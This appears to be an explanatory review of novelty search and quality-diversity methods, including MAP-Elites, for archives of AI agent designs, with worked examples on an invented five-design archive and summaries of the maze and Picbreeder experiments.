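# Novelty and quality-diversity criteria in archives of AI agent designs, and the behaviours they reward

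## How a search over agent designs keeps and reuses past designs

Automated agent design is the use of a computer program to search for better AI agents. A language model on its own only turns text into more text. Before it can do a task such as fixing a bug, it needs code around it that decides what goes into each prompt, which tools the model can call, which parts of its earlier work it sees, and when it should stop. People used to write all of this code by hand, but increasingly they have another language model write a version, test it and then write the next. Many of these searches store the designs produced so far in an archive and build new designs from them. Many also favour designs that are new, unusual or "interesting", as well as those that score well. Researchers disagree about whether that preference is worthwhile and what kinds of designs it adds to the archive.

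### What an agent design is

An agent design is all the code, prompts, tools and workflow around a model that turn it into an agent. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this the scaffold in their survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, and others call it the harness. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, write an agent as A = (M, H), where M is the model and H is the harness. The search changes only H while M stays frozen.

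An agent design can be short. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) gives one that fits in about thirty lines of Python. One prompt asks the model to think step by step and answer. Another asks it to criticise the answer and to output "True" if it is sure the answer is right. If it doesn't output "True", the answer and the criticism go back to the model for another attempt, for at most five rounds. A task takes two model calls if the first check returns "True" and eleven if none does. Raising the limit from five rounds to twenty, or adding a tool that runs the answer as code, gives a different design on the same model. The best design that the paper's search found for a set of visual puzzles can make 41 calls on a single puzzle, going by its code: five draft solutions, four pieces of feedback on each, three rounds of revision for each, and a final decision.

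### The loop

The program that writes new designs is the meta agent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, define it as an agent whose only task is to modify existing agents and generate new ones. One turn of a typical search goes like this:

1. The search picks a parent, a design already in the archive.
2. The meta agent reads the parent's code, often together with logs of the tasks it failed, and writes a modified version, the child.
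3. The search runs the child on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with checkable answers. The share it solves is its score.
4. The search decides whether to put the child in the archive, and starts again.

Wang and colleagues divide the same loop into more steps: select, rollout, analyze, mutate, validate, gate and record, where "gate" is the decision in step 4. *RSIHub* (2026) presents a toolkit for assembling searches out of interchangeable parts. Every search must supply five of these parts and may leave out the other four, one of which is called Novelty. Treating novelty as optional seems right, because the loop can run on scores alone and researchers add the preference for difference.

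In Wang and colleagues' experiments with four published search methods, a run of twenty generations cost about $720 to $2,400 in model calls. A search on that budget produces tens of child designs, perhaps a few hundred, so generating one from an unpromising parent is a real loss.

### Where a preference for difference can enter

There are four places to put it: the instruction to the meta agent, admission, eviction and parent selection.

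The instruction is the easiest to change, because it is a sentence or two in a prompt. Meta Agent Search, the algorithm of Hu and colleagues, prompts the meta agent to propose "interestingly new agents" and then to check its proposal against the archive before anything runs.

In step 4 of the loop, the search decides whether to admit a child to the archive. A search based only on scores might admit a child when it beats its parent. Wang and colleagues' method does this, and accepts a tie only when the child is cheaper to run. A search that rewards difference could also admit a worse child because the archive holds nothing like it. The strictness of the admission rule matters a good deal even when novelty isn't a criterion. Wang and colleagues replayed the admission decisions from finished runs under a tighter rule, which required higher average success and at most a small loss on what the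 incumbent design could already do. The best candidate was admitted in only six pools, down from fifteen. The tighter rule also left fewer designs to choose among, which has some value. After an adjustment for that, it did worse with one of the two harnesses they tested and better with the other, though the better result came from small sets in which the unmodified starting agent was the best design.

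An archive needs an eviction rule only when its size is limited. *GRAFT* (2026) describes a search that keeps a population of N agent programs, gives each a fitness score, and returns the highest scorer in the last population. When there are more than N candidates, the obvious rule is to remove the lowest scorer. A rule that preserves diversity would instead remove one of two designs that do nearly the same thing, even if both score well. Examples of removal by similarity are hard to find in agent design, probably because a design takes up very little storage and many searches never need to delete one.

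Much of the recent work applies its preference for novelty at step 1, parent selection. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) ranks archived agents by combining their score on coding tasks with the square root of a novelty measure, and the top K agents become parents together. The square root damps the novelty term, so score stays the main criterion. Choosing unusual parents leaves fewer children for the leader. *Organon* (2026) describes an example from a search for solutions to scientific and programming problems, rather than for agent designs. In one run, the agent in charge of the search gave candidates structurally distant from the leader up to 1.75 times the normal selection weight. It later dropped this bonus and gave the leader a weight of 2.5, because the extra attempts had gone to side branches while only the leader's line was still improving. This was one run on one problem, and a few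 more attempts on the side branches might have changed the result.

### Storage and reuse

An archive can keep many weak designs that the search rarely or never builds on. A design survives, in the sense that matters for later designs, when the search both stores it and goes back to it to produce new ones.

Several systems archive nearly every design they produce. Meta Agent Search keeps every finished design. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and adds to its archive any child that compiles and can still edit a codebase. Because these systems reject so few designs, almost all selection happens later, when the search picks a parent or, in a system like Meta Agent Search that has no single parent, when it chooses which old designs to include in the meta agent's prompt.

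El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, isolated that last choice. Their search stored every design in all conditions and varied only what the meta agent could read. It read either the whole archive, as in Meta Agent Search, only the seven hand-made designs the archive started with, or the seven best scorers so far. The best designs from these conditions scored 52.2, 55.9 and 55.2 percent respectively on held-out questions, averaged over four question-answering benchmarks and three runs. The spread between runs was too wide for the gap between the last two figures to be meaningful. The full archive's disadvantage against the starting designs is more believable, because it appeared on all four benchmarks. It shows that giving the meta agent all the old designs at once was a poor way to use them, but not that they are useless.

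*The View from Nowhere* (2026) uses a consolidation rate to measure how much of what an archive's designs can do reaches a new child. For a child with two parents, the rate covers tasks that neither parent solves but some other design in the population does, leaving out the design the run started from. It is the share of those tasks that the child solves. On the Polyglot coding benchmark, three runs of Group-Evolving Agents had rates of 37.0, 45.5 and 51.2 percent, while three runs of a rival method built to draw on the whole population reached 59.1, 81.0 and 78.7 percent. Children in the Group-Evolving Agents runs therefore missed around half or more of these tasks. A high rate doesn't prove reuse, because a child may solve such a task without borrowing anything from the design that solved it earlier.

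### Difference in code and difference in behaviour

One way to judge whether two designs differ is to compare their code. Meta Agent Search does roughly this, with a prompt that tells the meta agent to look for actual differences in implementation. Code is easy to compare and is available before any test has run, but its similarity can be a poor guide to how similarly two agents behave. Renaming the critic a "reviewer" and splitting one prompt into two can make the code look new, even if the agent still gets the same questions right and wrong. An agent can also cost four times as much to run after a change to the limit on rounds, which alters only one number in the code.

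The other answer compares what the designs do. This requires a behaviour descriptor, the set of measured features by which a search calls two designs alike or different. It might be the number of model calls per task, or the tools the agent uses, or the list of tasks it solves. Group-Evolving Agents uses that list, written as a vector with a 1 for each solved task and a 0 for each failure, and measures how far apart two vectors are by cosine distance. For vectors of this kind the formula is simple. If one design solves *a* tasks, the other solves *b*, and they have *c* solved tasks in common, then

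distance = 1 − c / √(a × b).

Cosine distance makes weak designs look more original than strong ones that differ on the same number of tasks. Suppose there are ten tasks, and two strong designs each solve nine but miss different ones. They share eight successes, so their distance is 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11. Two weak designs that each solve one task, and not the same one, share no successes, so their distance is 1, the maximum. Both pairs disagree on exactly two tasks.

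El and colleagues compared the designs from their experiment in the same way and acknowledged this bias. They found that the designs often behaved alike, and more so when the meta agent built on the top scorers. The designs were least similar when the meta agent read the whole archive, but they also performed worst in that condition, and by the arithmetic above some of their apparent variety could be failure. El and colleagues saw similar trends when they repeated the analysis with Hamming distance, which counts the tasks on which two designs disagree. This supports the general finding, though Hamming distance also counts failures on different tasks as variety.

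### An archive of five designs

An invented archive illustrates the choices. A "working child" is a modified version of a design that ran without breaking, whether or not the search stored it.

| Design | Score | Average model calls per task | Working children |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 0.48 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 0.30 | 12 | 1 |
| D | 0.10 | 40 | 0 |
| E | 0.35 | 1 | 2 |

Design A performs best. Design B is almost as good, and nobody has tried to improve it. Design E could be a bare prompt with no loop, and it solves a third of the tasks with a quarter as many calls as A. Design D makes forty calls per task and fails nine times out of ten.

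Suppose the search always builds on the top scorer. Given designs A to E with scores of 0.50, 0.48, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.35, it picks A. If the child scores 0.46, A is still on top, so the search picks A again, and it keeps doing so until a child of A scores above 0.50. It then builds on that child instead. The rule ignores the number of children and the number of calls, so even after nine failed attempts to improve on A, the tenth also starts from A. B, C, D and E stay in the archive but get no new descendants.

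A's lead over B may be due to chance, and B could easily score higher on a retest. On a benchmark of fifty tasks, the difference between 0.50 and 0.48 is one task. When Wang and colleagues ran unmodified starting agents eight times on the same 89 or 97 tasks, the success rate had a standard deviation of 2.3 to 4.8 percentage points across runs.

Wang and colleagues have some evidence on whether the rule is a mistake. They had every agent in four pools of four finished agents produce three children by the same process. The highest scorer did not show the largest average improvement in any pool. They also checked how often the selection rules of existing methods would have picked the parent that improved most. Scores were a decent guide on coding tasks, where the rules would have picked that parent 59.5 and 55.7 percent of the time for the two harnesses. They were a bad guide on customer-service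 tasks in banking, where the figures were 17.5 and 8.8 percent, below the 25 percent expected from a random pick.

Someone who favours building on A could fairly reply that we should not read too much into the first finding, because improvement here means the children's score minus the parent's own. By that measure, a parent at 0.30 whose children reach 0.45 beats a parent at 0.50 whose children reach 0.55, though anyone would rather deploy the second family. Three children per parent is also very few, and all sixteen agents were winners of earlier searches, so the pools contained nothing like D.

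There are four main proposals for giving designs other than A a turn. Novelty search rewards difference itself, because its advocates think the way to a very good design often leads through unpromising ones. Quality-diversity methods keep the best-scoring design of each kind, so E might compete only with other cheap designs. A third approach asks a language model which designs are interesting. A fourth keeps every working design and steers the search towards good parents with few children, which in this archive means B. The simpler alternative to all four is to follow the score. Researchers disagree about whether keeping weaker designs leads to better ones, which odd or extreme designs (D, for instance) stay in the archive as a result, and whether a language model can judge what is interesting.

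## The case for rewarding difference: novelty search and stepping stones

Rewarding difference for its own sake is the proposal furthest from selecting by score. The idea comes from evolutionary computation, where programs copy candidate solutions with small random changes, test the copies and build on some of them. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) introduced it as novelty search, and *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), by the same pair, gives the full argument. They worked with simulated robots, years before anyone searched over designs for language-model agents. Their results explain why people came to expect weak designs to lead to better ones, but they are not evidence that this happens with agents.

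### Why following the score can fail

Following the score works when each step towards a good solution raises it. Lehman and Stanley illustrate a case where this fails with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around two fingers when you pull them apart. To escape, you first push the fingers together, which seems to trap them more. A search that scored every move by how far apart the fingers were would reject this necessary first step.

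A problem is deceptive when a reasonable search that follows the score won't reach the goal in a reasonable time, because higher scores lead it away from the goal. Stepping stones are the intermediate solutions that the search has to pass through, some of which may score badly. Suppose someone gives an agent a tool for running code. At first the agent wastes calls on programs that crash, and its score falls from 0.50 to 0.45. A later change that puts the error messages into the next prompt would lift the score to 0.60, but a search that had discarded the 0.45 version could not build on it.

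Under this definition, the only way to tell whether a problem is deceptive is to run the search and see whether it fails. Whether it is deceptive also depends on how the search makes changes. A meta agent might add the tool and the error messages in one rewrite, while a program that makes small random changes would almost certainly need two steps. Agent design could therefore be less deceptive for a language model than for an older method, but we can't tell by how much from the maze results below.

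Older remedies for deception keep the candidates varied, for instance by making similar ones compete mainly with each other, but they still select by score. Lehman and Stanley warn that the score can mislead these methods too, and they call it an open question whether any method that relies only on the score can work when the score gives too little guidance. In another paper, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they argue that the more ambitious the goal, the less guidance the score gives about how to reach it. This is plausible for a goal that is many steps away, but it is a rule of thumb, and they offer it as an intuition backed by a few experiments.

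### How novelty search works

Novelty search keeps the usual loop of copying, changing and testing, and replaces the score with a measure of how unusual each candidate's behaviour is:

1. The experimenter chooses a behaviour descriptor. For a robot in a maze, it could be the point where the robot stops.
2. The search runs each new candidate and records its behaviour.
3. It finds the *k* candidates whose behaviour is closest, looking both in the current population and in an archive of past behaviours. The average distance to them is the novelty score.
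4. If the novelty score is above a threshold, the search adds the candidate to the archive.
5. The candidates with the highest novelty scores become the parents of the next generation.

Written as a formula, the novelty score of a candidate *x* is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ is the nearest neighbour of *x*, μ₂ the second nearest, and so on. Lehman and Stanley used *k* = 15. The goal does not appear anywhere in the five steps. The program compares each candidate with the goal only so that it knows when to stop.

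Novelty search uses the archive only as a record of past behaviours, which stops the population from drifting back to old behaviours that would then be counted as new. Parents come from the current population. Searches over agent designs usually draw parents from the archive as well, so a design that is not admitted is lost.

Lehman and Stanley argue that there are far fewer behaviours than candidates, so rewarding new behaviour doesn't mean trying everything. Many different neural networks, for example, make a robot stop in the same place. The world also restricts which behaviours are possible. In their example, a two-legged robot that can't yet walk is rewarded at first for falling over in new ways, but there are only so many ways to fall, and after a while it can only do something new by staying upright a little longer.

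They add that the order of discovery helps. Their robots' networks came from NEAT, an algorithm that starts with tiny networks and gradually adds parts, so simple behaviours appear before complicated ones. This argument doesn't carry over easily to agent design, because a language model can write a design that makes forty calls per task in the first round.

### The five designs ranked by novelty

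The invented archive from the previous section shows how much selecting for novelty differs from selecting for score. In this example, the behaviour descriptor is the number of model calls per task, the distance is the absolute difference between two such numbers, and *k* = 2.

| Design | Score | Calls per task | Two nearest designs | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.10 | 40 | C (28 away), B (35 away) | 31.5 |
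| C | 0.30 | 12 | B (7 away), A (8 away) | 7.5 |
| E | 0.35 | 1 | A (3 away), B (4 away) | 3.5 |
| B | 0.48 | 5 | A (1 away), E (4 away) | 2.5 |
| A | 0.50 | 4 | B (1 away), E (3 away) | 2 |

The order by novelty is the reverse of the order by score, so the best design ranks last. The exact reversal is an accident of the made-up numbers, but good designs will often have low novelty scores, because a search that has had some success tends to leave several similar designs around its best one.

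The threshold can also exclude the best design found so far. Suppose it is 3, and the search produces a design that makes six calls and scores 0.60, better than any before it. The design is one call away from B and two from A, so its novelty score is 1.5 and the search doesn't store it.

D's advantage doesn't last. Suppose the search builds on D and gets a child with 38 calls. D now has a close neighbour, and its novelty score drops to 15, which is still the highest in the archive. The search builds on D again and gets a child with 44 calls. The three designs in that region now score between 3 and 5, and C has the highest score, 7.5. The search therefore leaves this unpromising region after two children. It would have stayed if each child had made many more calls than its parent, because the number of calls has no upper limit and each child would have been more novel than the last.

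### The maze experiments

People took this idea seriously because of results from two simulated mazes. Lehman and Stanley gave a robot a fixed time to get from a starting point to a goal. Six sensors measured the distance to the walls, and four more registered the rough direction of the goal. The search had to find a small neural network that turned these readings into steering and speed. The medium map had dead ends close to the goal. On the hard map, the robot had to travel a long way away from the goal before it could reach it.

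They ran NEAT with the same settings and three different rewards. The first was the robot's straight-line distance from the goal at the end of the run, with shorter distances scoring higher. The second was novelty, with the robot's stopping point as the behaviour descriptor. The third was a random number, which amounts to picking parents at random. Each version had 40 runs per map, with up to 250,000 robots tested in each run.

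| Reward | Medium map, runs solved | Hard map, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random number | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium map novelty search was also about three times faster, testing an average of 18,274 robots before it found a solution, against 56,334 when the search rewarded closeness to the goal. On the hard map, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing at random, even though NEAT already includes a mechanism that protects unusual networks from competition.

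The result for walking was less dramatic. Over 50 runs with the two-legged robot, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average in fifteen seconds, compared with 2.88 metres when the search rewarded distance travelled. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from the distance-based search covered 6.8.

Herel, Zogatova and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms*, rebuilt the mazes and used a simpler network of fixed size in place of NEAT. Novelty search and the goal-based reward both solved the medium map in all 50 runs. On the hard map, novelty search succeeded in 23 of 50 runs and the goal-based reward in none. Novelty search therefore did better again, but without the near-certain success of the original experiment. The rerun differed in too many ways (sensors, network, method of mutation) to explain the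 lower success rate.

The maze experiments call for caution because straight-line distance is a terrible guide when walls block the way. Distance measured along the corridors would be an excellent guide, and the deception would disappear. Lehman and Stanley could reply that anyone who knows the corridors has already solved the maze, and that for ambitious problems nobody knows the route in advance. I find this reply persuasive for mazes, but an agent benchmark consists of many separate tasks and gives credit for each one, so a design that has made some progress will often score higher.

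The other is that the robot's stopping point was a very good behaviour descriptor, because the goal is a place. Lehman and Stanley tested how much the choice of descriptor mattered. When they recorded 200 positions along the robot's path instead of just the last one, the search did about as well. When they divided the maze into only sixteen squares and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical, the search was about three times slower. When they used closeness to the goal as the descriptor, novelty search solved the hard map in only 11 of 40 runs, because a robot stuck in a dead end counts as the same as one equally far from the goal on the right path. Using benchmark scores as the descriptor for agent designs would cause the same problem, since designs that behave differently can have the same score.

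### Picbreeder and the attempt to repeat it

The other experiment behind the idea of stepping stones was Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures. A small network produced each picture by calculating the brightness of every point from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. The site showed fifteen pictures, the user picked the ones they liked, and the site altered the networks behind those to make fifteen new ones. Users could publish a picture for others to continue breeding. Some users arrived with something in mind, but users as a group had no common goal.

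This process produced pictures of a butterfly, a car, an apple and a skull. The skull took 74 generations, and its ancestors included pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users picked those ancestors because they liked them, not because they were trying to make a skull.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, then tried to reproduce Picbreeder pictures by searching for them directly. They chose six that users had already made, used the same software, and replaced the user with a score for how closely a picture matched the target. They gave the search far more resources, with 150 pictures per generation and up to 30,000 generations, and ran it 20 times for each target.

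| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 |

The skull's lineage on Picbreeder took 74 generations of fifteen pictures, or about 1,100 in all, while each failed run evaluated 4.5 million. Even the networks that matched the two easiest targets were clumsy, with about three times as many functions as the originals, because the search had improved the match one small patch at a time and added a bit of network for each patch.

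To test whether the matching score was at fault, Woolley and Stanley gave the search the correct wiring for the Simple picture, so that it had to find only the connection strengths. It succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. They also argue that a stricter score would make things worse, because the early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye, and a better measure of resemblance would make the search more likely to discard them.

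I think a stronger objection is that Picbreeder never had to produce a skull. Woolley and Stanley chose the skull as a target after it had appeared, so they compared how hard it is to reach one particular picture with how easy it is to reach something worth keeping. They admit that evolving the skull again from scratch is virtually impossible, even for a person. They answer that Picbreeder's real achievement is a steady supply of interesting pictures, and that an algorithm deserves credit for this even if it never makes the same picture twice. This is fair if the goal is interesting pictures, but people who search for agent designs want a high score on a set of tasks. That goal is narrower than "something interesting" but much wider than one particular picture, since many different designs could get the same score. The re-evolution test therefore exaggerates how badly a score-following search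 over agents would do.

Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) returned to the same challenge with a quality-diversity method, which keeps the best match to the target among pictures of each kind. They report that it far outperformed a search that followed only the matching score. They credit stepping stones, because the method kept poor but unusual pictures and later turned some of them into good ones. This is better evidence for stepping stones than the original failure, because both searches had the same task. It also weakens the more radical claim in Woolley and Stanley's paper. The successful method still aimed at a target picture, so having a target can't be the whole problem. Most of the harm seems to come from keeping only the candidates closest to the target.

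### Large behaviour spaces

Novelty search did badly in one of Lehman and Stanley's mazes, a version of their hard map with two outer walls removed so that a robot could leave the maze. It solved this map in 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the goal solved it in 2. Every stopping point outside the walls is new, so a robot can earn a novelty reward there without learning anything about corridors.

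*Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) notes that a sufficiently varied collection will contain some useful stepping stones, but in a large space the search can devote most of its effort to regions that never lead to anything useful. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) adds that features unrelated to the task do the same harm. The test that recorded 200 positions for each robot made the space of behaviours enormous but did no damage, because the maze's walls meant that a robot could produce a new path only by getting better at moving through corridors. The harm seems to depend on how much of the space a candidate can reach without learning anything useful.

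The number of model calls per task is a lot like the maze without walls, because an agent can always make more calls without performing well.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) argue in *Novelty search* that in the long run the method behaves like uniform random search over behaviours, so every reachable behaviour becomes about equally likely. Random changes to a network mostly produce the same few common behaviours, and the experimenter has no direct way to produce a rare one. Novelty search evens this out, which would explain why it beat the lottery so easily on the hard map.

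The time a uniform search needs also depends on how rare the good behaviours are. If one reachable behaviour in a thousand is good enough, the search needs about a thousand tries on average. That is a small number in a simulated maze, where Lehman and Stanley's successful runs on the hard map tested 35,109 robots on average. A search that produces only tens or a few hundred agent designs may end long before it covers the behaviours evenly. With an archive that small, a novelty score averaged over fifteen neighbours would also include a large share of all the designs the search had produced.

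Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, argue more favourably that novelty search comes to favour lines that are easy to change, even when the space of behaviours is limited. This happens because candidates whose descendants easily reach new behaviours have more descendants with high novelty scores. If this carried over to agents, an archive chosen for novelty would gradually fill with designs that respond well to modification, which are useful as parents. This benefit builds up over many generations, though, so a search that stops after twenty might gain little from it.

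All of this depends on the descriptor, which a person chooses. *Agent Spaces* (2021) makes this its main criticism of novelty search, because the exploration, the diversity and the final result all rest on what the experimenter believes is worth measuring. A misleading idea of what counts as different can still misdirect the search, even though the method can escape a misleading score. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, explain that the search wanders among irrelevant differences if the descriptor is too detailed, and misses important ones if it is too crude. They also note an advantage of descriptors over hand-crafted scores, which is that the experimenter has to know which features matter but not the order in which a good solution will acquire them.

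### Minimal criteria and other repairs

Lehman and Stanley themselves proposed a fix in 2010, called minimal criteria novelty search. Candidates must pass a basic test before they can reproduce, and those that pass are selected for novelty. For a maze without outer walls, the test might be that the robot stays inside. Gomes and colleagues report that this method solved two maze tasks more consistently than either plain novelty search or selection by score.

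The Darwin Gödel Machine admits a child only if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, which is a loose minimal criterion in this sense. Most of the difficulty is in deciding how strict to be. In the archive of five designs, a minimum score of 0.30 removes D. C just passes and becomes the most novel design, while A still ranks last. A minimum of 0.40 leaves only A and B, so the search is choosing between two designs that do nearly the same thing.

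Gomes and colleagues list the ways in which a criterion can fail:

- It rules out some kinds of solution from the start, so the experimenter needs to know the problem well enough not to exclude the good ones.
- If no candidate passes, the search has nothing to select on and becomes random. The experimenter may have to evolve a passable candidate separately just to get started.
- If the criterion is very strict, most changes to a passing candidate produce one that fails, and the search wastes those tests.

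Their own version starts with a lenient minimum score and raises it during the search, so almost any candidate can reproduce early on but only fairly good ones can later. They report that it outperformed several other algorithms while keeping behaviour varied. On simulated swarms of robots, they also found that plain novelty search did about as well as following the score, even when the score wasn't deceptive. Agent designs are more expensive to test than simulated swarms, though, so the same may not hold for them.

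Another fix is to have a person choose which novel behaviours to follow. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, let a user watch the maze robots, pick promising ones, and run a short burst of novelty search from them. This found solutions three to four times faster than novelty search alone. The user may have had an unfair advantage, since a person watching the robots can presumably see where the maze's openings are. Still, the result suggests that novelty alone was a mediocre guide to which new behaviours deserved more attention.

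A search can also use novelty only to choose among candidates that are already good. Shahrzad, Fink and Miikkulainen (2018), in *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection*, tested this on sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap operations that put any list of a given length in order. They wanted networks with as few operations and parallel steps as possible. They call the problem highly deceptive, because the search may have to go through longer networks, or ones that sort some lists wrongly, to reach a shorter one. They took the top 20 percent of candidates and kept as parents the half that behaved most differently from the rest, whereas a standard search would have kept the top 10 percent.

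Adding novelty gave smaller sorting networks than the same search without it for most list lengths above eleven. But it worked only after the scoring had also been changed so that a network could no longer rank highly by being very short and sorting almost nothing. In preliminary runs, adding novelty to the original scoring gave no comparable improvement. The original scoring had let useless candidates into the pool, and choosing the most unusual members of that pool didn't help.

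## The case for keeping the best design of each kind

A search that follows the score builds only on the current leader, and novelty search can rank that leader last. Quality-diversity methods try to avoid both problems by making each design compete only with designs that resemble it. The search keeps the best design in each group, even if it scores badly next to the rest of the archive. Supporters say this produces a collection of good designs of different kinds, and that these designs serve as stepping stones, so the best one may end up better than anything a search on scores alone would find. There is good evidence that these methods produce varied collections, but whether they also produce a better winner is less clear because the results are mixed.

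### Competing only with neighbours

The idea of keeping the best design of each kind comes from work on simulated animals. When a program evolves creatures' bodies and rewards them for travelling far, a run usually ends with a single body plan, whichever is easiest to get moving. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, attributed this to competition between very different creatures. A cheetah's body suits fast travel better than an ant's, so a search that compares the two directly will not test how fast an ant can be.

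Their method gives each creature two scores. The first is a novelty score, which uses height, mass and number of active joints as the behaviour descriptor. The second is how many of its 15 nearest neighbours travel less far than it does. One creature ranks ahead of another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one.

One experiment compared four versions of an evolutionary search, each with 15 runs of 500 generations and 1,000 creatures per generation. One version rewarded only distance travelled, one rewarded only new bodies, one combined new bodies with competition against all other creatures, and one used local competition. Local competition was the best at filling the range of bodies with capable creatures, and a typical run ended with a mix of worm-like, one-legged and four-legged creatures. Rewarding only new bodies also produced variety, but the creatures couldn't move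 properly.

Combining novelty with competition against all other creatures produced the creature that travelled farthest. Local competition did no better on farthest distance travelled than rewarding distance alone. Lehman and Stanley accept this because they think a wide variety of well-adapted creatures is more interesting than a single champion, though someone who needs one coding agent may well disagree.

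Local competition also gives odd rankings when there are few candidates. If we compare each of the five invented designs from the earlier sections with the two nearest to it in model calls per task, A outscores both of its neighbours, B outscores one, and C, D and E outscore none. D has the highest novelty score, so it ranks ahead of C and E, even though both solve more tasks. C does badly because its nearest designs are A and B, which make less than half as many calls as it does.

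### The MAP-Elites algorithm

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, raise this objection to local competition: early in a run, the nearest neighbours may not be similar at all. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, replaces the shifting set of neighbours with niches that the user defines at the start:

1. The user chooses a score and one or more features, which form the behaviour descriptor.
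2. The user divides the range of each feature into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a niche, with room for one design.
3. The search generates some random designs, tests them and puts each in its niche. If two belong in the same niche, the better one stays.
4. The search picks an occupied niche at random, with equal chances for all, and makes a modified copy of the design in it.
5. It tests the copy and looks up the niche that matches the copy's features. If that niche is empty, the copy moves in. If not, the copy replaces the occupant only by scoring higher, and the search discards the loser.
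6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the budget runs out.

These steps don't use a novelty score. The search favours difference only because a design that lands in an empty niche has no existing design to beat. Every occupant has the same chance of producing the next child, whatever its score.

A child can land in a different niche from its parent, because the search places it by what it does when tested. A weak design could become a stepping stone this way. For example, if the meta agent cut most of the calls out of D, and the child made eight calls per task and scored 0.55, the child would replace A.

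### Five designs in four niches

For the invented archive, the number of model calls per task can serve as the only feature, with four intervals.

| Niche (calls per task) | Designs that fall in it | Design the search keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | E (0.35) | E |
| 3–9 | A (0.50), B (0.48) | A |
| 10–29 | C (0.30) | C |
| 30 or more | D (0.10) | D |

The search discards B, the second-best scorer, and keeps D, the worst. If another design makes seven calls and scores 0.49, the search will discard that too. It will keep D until another design makes at least thirty calls and scores more than 0.10. Because the niche was empty, the search would have kept D even if it had scored zero.

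Each of the four designs in this archive is also equally likely to be chosen as a parent, so a search that produces eighty children will make about twenty from D. If children make roughly as many calls as their parents, a child of E would make one call per task, a child of A four, a child of C twelve and a child of D forty. D's children would then make about 70 percent of all the calls in the tests.

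The choice of niche boundaries matters as much as the choice of feature. With niches of 1–4, 5–9, 10–29 and 30 or more calls, E would compete with A and lose, while B would have a niche to itself. The search would then keep B, the second-best scorer, and discard E, the cheapest design, although the designs are unchanged.

One argument for the four original niches is that a user may have good reason to want the best agent at each price. A user with millions of easy questions might prefer E to A. B would add little for that user, since it does much the same thing as A at about the same price. The argument is weaker if the user wants only the highest score, because B would probably be a better parent than D.

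### Coverage and total quality

Researchers usually measure such an archive in two ways. Coverage is the share of niches that contain a design. Total quality, or the QD-score, is the sum of the scores of all the designs in the niches. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, define both in this way. In the example, all four niches are full, so coverage is 100 percent, and

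total quality = 0.35 + 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 1.25.

D contributes 0.10 to the total. Improving A from 0.50 to 0.60 would add the same amount, although the user would care far more about the better agent. A search that ended with only one design, at 0.90, would have a total quality of 0.90 and a coverage of 25 percent, so it would score lower on both measures than an archive whose best design solves half the tasks. A method with higher coverage and total quality may therefore not have found a better top design.

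*Quality Diversity* (2016), which uses the QD-score to compare searches in mazes, explicitly assumes that all parts of the behaviour space are equally important. Mouret and Clune's preferred measure, global reliability, makes the same assumption. It divides the best score a run achieved in each niche by the best that any run achieved there, counts an empty niche as zero, and averages the results. If no design with thirty or more calls had ever scored above 0.10, D would get full marks.

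### What Mouret and Clune found

Mouret and Clune's most favourable result came from small neural networks that recognised patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel "retina". MAP-Elites sorted the networks by modularity and connection cost. Over 20 runs, it had better coverage and reliability than evolution that selected on score alone, local competition or random sampling, and it also found the best single network. They think this is because the problem is deceptive.

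The second test used simulated soft robots, sorted by how much bone they contained and how much of the available space their bodies filled. MAP-Elites again filled the map far better than the alternatives, but its best robot was not significantly faster than the best one from a search on speed alone. In the niches that each method filled, MAP-Elites' robots were further from the best known for each niche, probably because it had spread its tests over so many more niches. Some runs hadn't finished when the paper was written, so the comparison uses eight runs of MAP-Elites and seven and five runs of the two other methods. The paper describes all its data as preliminary and cautions against drawing firm conclusions.

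They also traced the ancestry of the good networks. Most had a parent in a nearby part of the map, but the full ancestry of four final networks crossed long distances through it. They cite a related experiment by Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in which MAP-Elites found better designs in each niche than separate searches that each aimed at one niche. This is good evidence for stepping stones, because both methods were trying to fill the same niches.

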